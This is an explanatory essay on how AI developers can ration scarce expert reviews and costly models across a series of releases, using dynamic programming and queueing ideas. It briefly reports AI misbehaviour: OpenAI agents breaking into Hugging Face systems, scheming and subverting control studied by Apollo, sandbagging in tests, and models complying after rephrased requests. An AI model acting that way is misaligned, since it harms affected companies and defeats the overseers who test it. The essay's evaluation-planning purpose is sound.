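# When to spend scarce reviewers and high-reliability AI models across a series of releases

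## What is scarce, and what a release programme is

Organisations that build AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Much of this testing is automatic and cheap enough to repeat for every model. Some of it takes skilled people weeks or months, or needs an AI model too expensive to run on everything, so an organisation that releases models often cannot test every release this thoroughly. It has to decide how much of this scarce testing each release gets before anyone has seen the next one. No single field has worked out how to make that choice for AI. The useful ideas come from dynamic programming (the mathematics of decisions made one after another), the study of queues, research on sending easy work to cheap models and hard work to good ones, and a debate among people concerned with existential risk about whether effort does more good early or late.

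Developers already test in two layers. OpenAI runs automated evaluations at scale and adds deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers, according to the newspaper Business Standard, which also reports that much of the industry's testing stays inside the companies. Automated evaluations need fewer resources, so they can serve as a *minimum standard*, a level of review that every release must meet whatever the budget. The deeper assessments need more resources and are the ones to ration.

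### Counting releases

A *release programme* is a planned or expected series of releases that draw on the same reviewers, models or money. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched new models at least five times between 9 June and 9 November 2026, or about once a month (own count). Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) announced a cheaper model on 30 June, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced another pair in September. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November. At least one Opus model also launched between 30 June and 9 November, since the Sonnet announcement used Opus 4.8 as its stronger point of comparison and Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2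 launched* compares the November models with Opus 5.5.

The number of releases depends on what counts as a release. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so reviewers have one model to examine for whether it deceives its developer, but two sets of safeguards to test. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic also loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. This update appears on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, but it had no new version number, so a planner who counts only version numbers would miss it.

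Products built on models are released even more often. According to Claude Help Center's *Release notes*, users of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's computer application, have been able to choose between two release channels since 17 November. "Latest" delivers a new version about once a day, and "Stable" delivers fewer versions after more testing. At one version a day, a programme has about 365 releases a year, and no one will assign a team of experts to each.

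For an outside evaluator with several clients, the programme includes all its clients' releases. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight launches from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November.

### What a deep review takes

A *deep review* is an intensive examination of one release by skilled people, a premium model or both. It takes too many resources to do for every release. For example, on 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (AI models covertly working against their developers), is contributing six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages a model to subvert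 control, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it does so while OpenAI uses it internally, and whether its reasoning would reveal the subversion.

The other three have narrower assignments. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, under terms it published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both sides plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, according to OpenAI text quoted in the newsletter thezvi. METR, another evaluator, will look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far. Goodfire, whose researchers study the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs mainly for OpenAI's own staff, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. METR's assignment is the closest to a deep review of one release.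 Apollo's covers several models and stages of development, but it gives the clearest idea of the labour involved.

That labour comes to about 500 person-days if all six people work full time for four months, at 21 working days a month (own calculation). A smaller investigation followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site, which is 18 person-days, not counting any work they did elsewhere. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often left out key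 details or was simply wrong. So when reviewer time is short, a review may still take place under the same name but be less thorough.

Spending more hours on the finished model would not fully solve this. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is still correct because a test at the end cannot prevent harm that happens during training.

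Access is a separate limit from time, since a team can have four months and still be unable to speak to the people it needs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says the access it received was not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. In the same report, OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

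### What makes a model premium

A *premium model* is the most reliable AI model available to the organisation, when price, usage caps or restricted access limit its use. Mythos 5.2 is limited by both price and access. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has approved, chiefly in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, costs the same and is open to the public. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also costs $8 and $40, four times as much as the weaker GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, according to TecAdmin's table.

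Those prices add up when people use the models all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A team of six working for four months would use about $1.2 million worth at the median rate and about $11.6 million worth at the higher rate (own calculation). These researchers work at a company that runs its own models, and a review team might use far less, but the figures show that the model can be a large part of the cost of a deep review.

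A high price also doesn't prove that a model is reliable at a given task. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than Fable 5.2 on one automation benchmark, 53.9% to 51.4%, at half the standard price or less. Business Standard reports that when Anthropic tested a model on judging proposals for AI safety research, it agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. The premium model for a given review is the one that makes the fewest serious mistakes in that review, and an organisation has to run trials to find out which model that is.

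### Capacity that keeps and capacity that does not

Different kinds of scarcity need different remedies. When price is the limit, more money helps. When the limit is a usage cap, which restricts how much a customer may use in an hour or a week, the only options are to wait or to reach a new agreement with the provider. Restricted access requires approval. Reviewer hours can grow through hiring or moving people from other work, and both happened in 2026. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% from January to September, and Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees towards such work while it postponed its next model's training, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

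Expertise is the slowest resource to grow. Learning to tell a harmless oddity in a training run from a dangerous one may take years of practice, so a budget approved in March will not produce a new expert by June. Moving experienced engineers is quicker because they are already trained, but it takes them away from their other work. Experts are also not interchangeable. Anthropic recommends bringing in psychologists, biologists or political scientists depending on the risk, and a spare week from one of them does little to help with a question in another's field. A developer can also lose expertise, as OpenAI did when it fired three safety employees before the pilot. One of them had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

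Funding does not end the scarcity for outside evaluators either. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI covers the computing cost and on-site equipment, but Transluce has to find staff time elsewhere. Goodfire is in a different position, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Apollo plans to grow, with a Washington office in June and more hiring late in the year (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). It also warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too few resources.

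The most important distinction for planning is between storable and perishable capacity. *Storable capacity* can be saved for later. If an organisation does not spend $100,000 on a premium model in March, it can still spend that money in September. *Perishable capacity* is lost if nobody uses it. A reviewer's time is perishable, even though her skill lasts for years, because an idle week in March does not give her an extra week in September. A weekly usage allowance is also perishable if the unused part lapses.

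Declining to review a minor release may be wise if the review would have cost money, because the organisation keeps that money for later. If the reviewers are on salary and have nothing else to do, declining saves nothing, and the only reason to keep them free is that a more urgent release might arrive while they are busy. A *reserve* is capacity that an organisation deliberately keeps free for needs that have not yet appeared.

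Whether a resource is perishable or storable can change. Money becomes perishable when a department must return what it has not spent by December. A contract that lets the client call in an outside team at any time of the year makes reviewer time storable for the client, though the evaluator must then keep people available. The buying power of stored money also changes with model prices. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, and a sum held back in September bought 25% more of its successor in November (own calculation). By contrast, Gemini 4 Carbon's introductory price doubled after 30 November.

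### Six releases and two reviews

The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a review has a one-in-ten chance of preventing 50 units of harm and otherwise prevents none, its expected value is 5 units. The *review value* of a release is the expected harm that reviewing it would prevent. A risky release can still have a low review value, because a review prevents no harm if it cannot find the flaw or if nobody acts on the finding.

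*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best later use that an organisation gives up by using a resource now. If its last review could avert 5 units of harm today or 8 in June, the opportunity cost of using it today is 8 units, regardless of the review's price. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question about what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The trades were hypothetical, so the figures are a rough guide at best. The *horizon* is the number of releases, or the length of time, remaining, and it determines how many later uses there are to give up.

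Suppose an organisation has six releases in a year and money for two deep reviews. The releases arrive one at a time, and the organisation learns each release's review value only when that release is ready. This value is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means a deep review would avert no harm and 1 means it would avert as much as a review of any release in the programme could. Until then, every number in that range is equally likely, whatever the values of earlier releases. The organisation must decide at once whether to use a review. It cannot return to a release it has let through or review the same one twice, and a review left over after the sixth release is worth nothing. It wants to maximise the expected total review value over the year.

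Suppose the six values turn out to be 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. An organisation that reviews the first two releases collects a total of 0.9. With hindsight, it would have reviewed the third and fifth and collected 1.7. But on the day of the first release, it sees only the 0.6 and has two reviews left, with five more releases to come.

An organisation can use a *threshold rule*, under which it spends a review only if the review's value exceeds a threshold that depends on the time and budget left. When the resource can be divided into small amounts, as money for a premium model can, the organisation can make similar decisions using a *shadow price*. This is the value of one more unit of the limited budget, and the organisation charges it against every use.

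The example simplifies the real situation. It has six releases a year, about half Anthropic's pace from June to November. It assumes that a review takes no time, whereas Apollo's team will be busy for four months and could complete at most three such engagements a year. It also assumes that the two reviews can be saved for later, as money or a contract for help on call can. A salaried team would face a different problem because its free weeks expire.

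## Which releases gain most from a deep review

In the six-release example, the organisation knew each release's review value as soon as the release was ready. In practice, someone has to estimate that value. The estimate is easier to explain without timing, so suppose that all the releases are ready at once and the organisation has to divide a fixed amount of review among them.

### Estimating review value

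Review value is the product of three chances and the harm at stake:

review value = p × d × a × H

Here p is the chance that the release has a serious flaw that routine tests have missed, d is the chance that a deep review would find it, and a is the chance that the finding would lead the organisation to fix the flaw, add a safeguard or stop the release. H is the harm that this would avert. If a release could have several kinds of flaw, the organisation can estimate the product for each kind and add the results.

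Sending the best reviewers to the riskiest release can waste their time, as the table shows. The figures are illustrative and assume that acting on a finding removes all the harm (own calculation).

| Release | p | d | a | H | Risk (p × H) | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Coding agent | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60 | 12 | 5.8 |
| Customer-service assistant | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 3.6 |

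Reviewers would avert almost six times as much harm by examining the coding agent as by examining the flagship model, even though the flagship is by far the riskiest release. The flagship launches in a week, a fix would take a month of retraining, and there is only a 5% chance that the company would postpone the launch, so reviewers might well find a flaw that nobody could fix in time.

The flagship's low review value depends on the company's choices. If the company became willing to postpone the launch, and a rose to 0.8, a review would avert 16 units of harm, more than reviews of the other two releases combined. A low value of a may therefore be a reason to move the launch date rather than skip the review. If it justified skipping the review, a company could avoid reviewing its most dangerous model by promising customers an early date. A late finding can also help the flagship's successor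 if both models share the flaw, so an estimate of the review's value that ignores this benefit is too low.

### Evidence from checking single answers

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, but on single answers instead of releases. They asked which of an AI system's answers people should check when they cannot check them all. Their score multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by how much the error matters, then divides by the cost of checking. Ease of correction corresponds roughly to d and a combined.

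The researchers built 720 answers from two public datasets, one on financial reports and one on scientific claims. They made half of the answers wrong by changing a number, reversing a direction, adding an unsupported claim, overstating the scope or drawing the wrong conclusion. They then compared ranking the answers by risk alone with ranking them by estimated review value, with reviews limited to 144 answers (20%).

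Ranking by review value led to about 102 corrections, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk, because more of its reviews went to wrong answers that the available evidence was enough to correct. This left 71.6% of the wrong answers uncorrected under the review-value ranking and 88.1% under the risk ranking. The share of wrong answers left unreviewed was nearly the same, at 60.0% for review value and 60.5% for risk, because both rankings used almost every review on a wrong answer. With 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, at least 60% had to go unreviewed.

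However, when errors were weighted by severity, ranking by review value left 66.8% of the total weight unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for ranking by risk. The most severe errors in this benchmark were hard to correct, so ranking by review value tended to put them below the cut-off for review.

The benchmark gave no credit for withholding an answer that nobody could correct. But if reviewers find that a model deceives its developer and nobody knows how to fix it, the developer can still withhold the model. Counting only repairs when estimating *a* would therefore steer reviewers away from some of the worst flaws.

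The size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to releases. The errors were artificial, the researchers set the scores for ease of correction by hand, and no human reviewers took part. When the researchers raised all the inputs to those scores by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (88.8% against 88.1%). When they shifted the inputs at random by up to 0.3, ranking by review value still did better 84.3% of the time. Random mistakes in the estimates therefore mattered less than consistently overestimating what reviewers could fix.

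### When a review does harm

A review can also make things worse if it overturns a correct judgement. In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a system that answers every question with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and sends some questions on to a larger one, Qwen3-8B, whose answer replaces the original. On multiple-choice questions from three standard benchmarks, the small model was right 61.8% of the time and the larger model 68.9%. The larger model corrected a wrong answer on 12.4% of the questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5.3%.

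Both models therefore failed on about 26% of the questions, and the larger model corrected only about a third of the small model's mistakes (own calculation). Sending the larger model the questions that the small model is likely to get wrong would thus waste many calls. Wang and colleagues trained a router to estimate the chance that the larger model would correct a wrong answer and the chance that it would spoil a right one, and ranked questions by the difference. They proved that this ranking gives the highest expected accuracy for a fixed number of equally expensive calls if the estimates are right.

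When the router sent half of the questions to the larger model, accuracy reached 69.4%, slightly higher than when the larger model answered all of them. The difference is about 13 questions in the test set (own calculation). Some of the paper's more detailed figures also do not match its totals, so the totals for corrected and spoiled answers are better evidence than the comparison between routers.

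The organisation should likewise subtract the harm that reviewing a release might cause. A false alarm can delay a safe and useful product or prompt a late change that introduces a new flaw. If a review of the customer-service assistant had a 10% chance of causing 10 units of loss, the review's value would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. This correction matters especially when a premium model does the reviewing, because a model that is better on average can still be worse on a particular case.

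### Dividing the budget

If every review costs the same and the organisation can afford three, it should review the three releases with the highest review value. When costs differ, a common rule is to rank releases by review value per unit of cost and review them in that order until the budget runs out. The rule comes from work on the knapsack problem, a mathematical puzzle about choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size.

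This ranking can fail when reviews are all-or-nothing. Suppose an organisation has ten reviewer-weeks and three releases:

- A video model takes six weeks to review, and the review averts 9 units of harm.
- A search tool takes five weeks, and the review averts 7 units.
- A translation model takes five weeks, and the review averts 6.5 units.

The video model ranks first, at 1.5 units averted per week of review. Reviewing it leaves four weeks, which is too short to review either of the others. Skipping it and reviewing the other two averts 13.5 units instead of 9 (own calculation).

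Following the ranking loses at most the value of the first review that does not fit in the budget. This loss is small when each review uses a small part of the budget, but a deep review usually uses a large part, so the loss can be large. An organisation with few releases can avoid it by checking every combination of reviews, since ten releases give only 1,024 combinations.

The ranking also fails when reviews overlap, as they would for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model. After choosing each review, the organisation should recalculate the value of the remaining reviews.

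When reviewers can split their time, the organisation should spend each week on the release where it would avert the most harm. Suppose that a perfect review would avert 12 units of harm from a coding agent and 6 from a search tool, and that each week of review averts half of the avertable harm that remains. Successive weeks would avert 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 units on the coding agent, and 3, 1.5 and 0.75 on the search tool. An organisation with four weeks should spend two on the coding agent, one on the search tool and the last on either. This would avert 13.5 units, compared with 11.25 if it spent all four weeks on the coding agent (own calculation).

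Review time is best divided when the last bit of time on each reviewed release averts the same amount of harm. Otherwise, the organisation could avert more harm by moving time between releases. Let V(t) be the harm averted by reviewing a release for time t, and V′(t) the extra harm averted per additional hour. The organisation should choose the times so that V′(t) equals the same number, λ, for every release it reviews. A release gets no review if even the first hour would avert less harm than λ.

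The number λ is the shadow price of reviewer time. In the example, a fifth week would avert another 1.5 units, so the shadow price is 1.5 units a week. A manager can use it to judge requests one at a time, approving a week of review only if the team shows that the week would avert at least 1.5 units. Once the organisation puts a money value on harm, the shadow price is also the most it should pay for an extra week.

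Wang and colleagues propose the same method for a larger model whose calls vary in cost. The system sends a question to the larger model only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the call times a fixed multiplier. If the multiplier is too low, the budget runs out, and if it is too high, money stays unspent. The operator adjusts it until expected spending matches the budget.

Dividing review time so that the last week on each release adds equal value works only if each extra week adds less than the one before. Many deep reviews start slowly because the evaluators first have to get access and build their tests. If evaluators find nothing in the first three weeks of any review, an organisation that spends three weeks on each of four releases wastes all twelve. It should give each release either a full deep review or none.

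An organisation can also use this reasoning within a single review to decide which questions need a person and which it can leave to an AI model. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice using about 3,400 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model assessed each paper on ten aspects, and the researchers added human assessments for some of those aspects. In their simplest model, the value of asking a person about an aspect depends on how much that aspect affects the final score and how uncertain it remains after the AI assessment.

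With 20–30% of the human assessments, the researchers predicted the final scores about as well as with all of them. This is evidence that selective questions can save reviewers' time. It isn't evidence that such questions can catch flaws human reviewers miss, because the researchers treated the reviewers' scores as correct and tried to match them.

### Cheap tests first, experts afterwards

All these calculations need an estimate of p, but getting one from a deep review takes a lot of expert time. Developers therefore run quicker tests on many models and use the results to decide where experts should look. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes such a procedure for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Every model the framework covers must go through automated tests with preset warning levels before release. An internal committee,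 the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If the committee needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.

This is a sensible use of experts because it sends them to cases where their findings could change the decision. OpenAI also commits not to release a model above the "High" threshold until its safeguards are good enough. If it keeps that commitment, a is high for such models, and the problem with the flagship in the example should not arise. But the testing rules do not set priorities when two releases need the same experts.

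If OpenAI found that a model did not cross the High threshold, versions that it distils (trains to imitate the original), fine-tunes or compresses ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that a version has become significantly more capable. This rule saves reviews where p is probably low, but a mistake about the original can carry over to every version. The original therefore deserves more review than its own release would justify.

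OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of safety procedures under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, describes the same sequence of automated tests and expert evidence. According to the framework, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. An organisation short of reviewers can do the same, applying the stronger safeguards without waiting for a deep review. This makes sense when the safeguards cost less than the review and are likely to work.

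OpenAI's procedure may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's original thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, so routine protection can use a large share of the budget. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Finding a flaw during research leaves more time to fix it than finding it just before launch, so earlier review can raise a.

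### Flaws that cheap tests miss

Relying on automated tests can also lead an organisation to send its experts to the wrong releases. If every release that passes gets a low p, experts never look at those releases, and the organisation does not learn what the tests missed. Suppose that ten of 100 releases have a serious flaw and the tests catch six. The other four have flaws that only a deep review would find, but they are among the 94 releases that passed, so an organisation that gives deep reviews only to the six will miss them.

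There are good reasons to expect such flaws. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic researchers criticized single-prompt tests because a model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user has rephrased it several times. OpenAI also lists "sandbagging" as a concern, meaning that a model performs differently in a test than in real use. When a model hides a dangerous ability in this way, its test result is reassuring because the test is flawed.

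A partial answer is to give deep reviews to a random sample of the releases that passed. This helps because reviewers who follow their suspicions tend to look for the kinds of flaws they already know. OpenAI's framework provides for periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, though it does not require that models be chosen at random.

A small sample has a modest direct benefit, since five random reviews among the 94 releases have about a 20% chance of including any of the four flawed ones (own calculation). Apart from any deterrent effect on development teams, the greater benefit is an estimate of how often the cheap tests fail. The organisation can use it to correct p for every release that passes and to decide whether the tests need improvement.

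Reliably estimating the share of flawed releases takes many reviews. If deep reviews of ten randomly chosen releases find no flaws, the true share could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If thirty reviews find none, the upper limit is 9.5% (own calculation). Both limits assume that a deep review finds every flaw, and they double if it finds only half.

A developer that releases a dozen major models a year would need two and a half years to collect thirty such reviews, even if it reviewed every model. A company that updates its application daily could collect thirty within a year if each review were short enough. Random sampling therefore works better for frequent, small releases than for major models. A developer of major models can at least sample the most dangerous ones at a higher rate, but it must then give every model some chance of selection and correct for the unequal chances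 when it estimates how often the tests fail.

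## Spending a review now or saving it

When several releases are ready together, an organisation can compare them and review the ones with the highest review value. When they arrive one at a time, it has to weigh the current release against ones that nobody has built yet. Dynamic programming handles this by starting at the end of the programme, where the choice is easy, and working back to the present.

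### Working backwards from the last release

In the example with six releases and two reviews, every review value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the organisation still has a review when the sixth release arrives, it should use that review, because a leftover one is worth nothing. On average, that review will avert 0.5 units of harm.

Suppose two releases remain and the organisation has one review. Saving the review for the last release would avert 0.5 units on average, so the organisation should review the fifth release only if that would avert at least 0.5. Half the time the fifth release meets this threshold, and reviewing it then averts 0.75 on average. The other half, the organisation reviews the last release and averts 0.5 on average. One review with two releases left is therefore worth 0.625, the average of 0.75 and 0.5. This figure becomes the threshold when three releases remain,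 and the organisation can work back to the first release in the same way.

Suppose the organisation has two reviews left and three releases remain, including the current one. If it uses a review now, it will have one review for the last two releases, which is worth 0.625. If it saves both, it can review both of the last two releases, which is worth 1. Using a review now therefore reduces later value by 0.375, so it is worthwhile only if the current release's value is at least that high.

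The general version needs some notation. Let V(n, k) be the total review value that the organisation can expect when n releases remain, counting the current one, and it has k reviews. Let X be the value of reviewing the current release. Then

V(n, k) = E[max(V(n−1, k), X + V(n−1, k−1))]

The first term inside the brackets is the value of saving the review, which leaves k reviews for the other n−1 releases. The second is the value of using it, which brings X now and leaves k−1 reviews for later. The organisation takes the larger of the two. E means the average over all possible values of X. When no releases or no reviews remain, V is 0. A formula that gives the value at one step in terms of the values at the next is called a *recursion*.

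Using the review is at least as good as saving it when X + V(n−1, k−1) ≥ V(n−1, k). Moving one term to the other side gives the threshold rule:

review if X ≥ V(n−1, k) − V(n−1, k−1)

The right-hand side is the difference one more review would make to the later releases. It is both the opportunity cost of using the review now and the shadow price of a review at that point in the programme.

When all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the thresholds can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The organisation gets V(n−1, k) if it saves the review, and X − c more if it spends the review when X is above the threshold c. Across all values of X, this adds (1 − c)²/2 on average, so V(n, k) = V(n−1, k) + (1 − c)²/2. The thresholds are as follows (own calculation).

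| Releases left, including this one | Threshold with two reviews left | Threshold with one review left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.634 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.742 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold for spending a review falls as fewer releases remain, because there are fewer chances to find a better use for the review. The threshold is higher with one review left than with two, because the organisation would save its only review for the later release where it would be most useful.

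### How much the rule gains

An organisation that follows these thresholds can expect to avert 1.476 units of harm (own calculation). Reviewing the first two releases, the last two, or any other pair chosen in advance would avert 1.0 on average, because each release has an average value of 0.5. The gain therefore comes from being selective, and waiting helps only because it gives the organisation more releases to choose from.

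Choosing with perfect hindsight would avert 1.571 units on average, the expected total of the two highest values out of six. The threshold rule therefore achieves about 83% of the improvement possible with hindsight (own calculation).

With the values 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the organisation skips the first release because 0.6 is below 0.634, and the second because 0.3 is below 0.579. It reviews the third because 0.8 is above 0.5. With one review and three releases left, the threshold rises to 0.625, so it skips the fourth, at 0.5, and then reviews the fifth, at 0.9. The two reviewed releases have a total value of 1.7, the highest total possible with hindsight.

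The same rule can perform badly when the values arrive in a different order. If they were 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each of the first four would fall just short of its threshold. The organisation would review the last two and avert 0.3 units, whereas reviewing the first two would have averted 1.1. The rule is best on average, so one bad year is weak evidence against it.

The recursion also gives the value of a larger budget. At the start of the programme, one review is worth 0.800 units of averted harm, a second adds 0.676 and a third adds 0.558 (own calculation). An organisation should buy a third review before the programme begins if it costs less than the value of averting 0.558 units of harm.

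All these figures assume that the organisation knows how likely each review value is, which is seldom true. They also assume that harms simply add up, which is wrong if a single failure could end the programme.

### Rare dangers, early endings and leftover reviews

Many programmes consist mostly of small updates, with an occasional release that could do serious damage. Suppose an organisation has one review for six releases, and reviewing a release averts 10 units of harm with probability 0.1 and 1 unit otherwise. Saving the review for the last release would avert 1.9 units on average, so the organisation should not use it earlier on a release where it would avert only 1. It should wait for a release where the review would avert 10, and use the review on the sixth release if none appears before then. This policy averts 5.22 units on average, compared with 1.9 for using the review immediately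 (own calculation).

There is a 53% chance that none of the six releases is worth 10, so more often than not an organisation that follows the best policy will avert only 1 unit and gain nothing by waiting. A manager who judges the policy by its most common result would probably abandon it, even though waiting lost nothing in those cases, since every release was worth 1.

Waiting matters much less when the releases are alike. If every value between 1.8 and 2.0 were equally likely, the average would again be 1.9, but the best policy would avert only 1.96 (own calculation). The extra 0.06 is probably not worth the effort of estimating the values and applying the thresholds.

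A programme may also end early, for example because the company cancels a product line or runs out of money. If there is a 20% chance of this after every release, a saved review loses a fifth of its value at each step, because it is useful only if another release arrives. In the earlier example of a single review with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, this lowers the threshold at the first release from 0.775 to 0.498 (own calculation).

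An organisation that overlooked this risk and kept the original thresholds would avert 0.555 units on average. It would avert 0.624 with the corrected thresholds and 0.5 by using the review on the first release. Waiting too long loses most of the benefit of waiting, because all six releases have only a 33% chance of happening. Even with no planned last release, the threshold would be only 0.5, since the next release would always be just as uncertain (own calculation). The results are the same if the organisation might lose the review instead of the programme, for example because a provider withdraws access to a premium model.

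The simplest case is a constant chance that the series will end. *Optimal Assignment for a Random Sequence with an Unknown Number of Jobs* (Nakai, 1985) studies a decision-maker who has only partial information about how many jobs remain. The best policy depends on that information as well as on the current job. For a release programme, news that the company has cancelled next year's model should immediately lower the threshold for spending a review.

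The thresholds in the table fall to 0 because a leftover review is worth nothing. If unspent money lapses at the end of the year, reviewers spend the last part of the year on releases that hardly need them. If the organisation can carry the money into the next year, the thresholds should fall only to the value of a saved review. For example, if a saved review would avert 0.6 units in next year's programme, the threshold with one review left would start at 0.816 and fall to 0.6 at the last release (own calculation).

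### Reviews that differ in length or strength

Operations researchers developed these calculations for jobs, cargo and investments. In *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Kleywegt and Papastavrou (1998) considered items that arrive at random times. A decision-maker with limited capacity must accept or reject each item, and learns its size and reward only when it arrives. They name applications including freight transport, selling assets and choosing investment projects.

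When releases arrive in continuous time, the decision to spend a review depends on the time left rather than the number of releases left. This suits an organisation that knows its budget must last until December but not how many releases will come before then. If a month passes without a release, the organisation should usually lower its threshold for spending a review, because it can expect fewer releases in the time that remains.

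Kleywegt and Papastavrou derived their solutions for items of equal size. Deep reviews vary in length, but the same recursive reasoning applies. If a review would use s units of the budget, the organisation should compare its value with the loss from having s fewer units later. Suppose that four releases remain, including the current one, and the budget covers two standard reviews. A standard review of the current release must avert at least 0.5 units. If this release needs a double-length review and the later ones need only standard reviews, the double-length review must avert at least 1.195 (own calculation). That is more than twice as much because the double-length review would use the whole budget, and the organisation loses more by giving up its last review than by giving up the first of two.

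Reviews can also differ in strength. Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1972), in *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem*, asked how to assign n workers to n jobs that arrive one after another. Each worker has a success rate p and each job a random value x, and the expected reward is p times x. Each worker can take only one job.

The best policy divides the possible job values into n ranges. A job in the lowest range goes to the worker with the lowest success rate, a job in the next range to the next worker, and so on up to the best. The boundaries depend on how many jobs remain and how their values are distributed, but not on the success rates. The example with two reviews is a special case in which two workers have a success rate of 1 and four have a success rate of 0, because a release that gets no deep review is like a job given to a worker who never succeeds.

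An organisation could use this result to ration an expert team and a premium model together. Suppose the team averts 90% of the harm that a perfect review would avert, the premium model averts 60%, and each is available for only one of six releases. The value of a perfect review for each release is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first release should get the team if that value is above 0.775, the premium model if it is between 0.634 and 0.775, and neither if it is lower. Together, the team and the model would avert an average of 1.126 units of harm across the six releases (own calculation).

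If a new version of the premium model raised its share from 60% to 80%, the boundaries would stay the same. The organisation therefore only has to know which reviewer is better, not by how much. This helps because it can often rank its reviewers long before it can measure how many flaws each misses. But it works only if the better reviewer is better by the same proportion on every release. A biologist and a model that is good at finding software bugs have no single ranking, because which one is better depends on the release. Derman, Lieberman and Ross also considered more general rewards that depend on both the worker and the job, which is closer to that situation.

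New reviewers may also join during the programme. In *Stochastic Sequential Assignment Problem with Arrivals*, Righter (2011) let workers arrive over time and showed that the best policy still uses thresholds, with better workers taking more valuable jobs. The total value also rises when job values vary more, which agrees with the difference between the rare-danger example and the one with nearly identical releases.

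### Limited overrides in homelessness services

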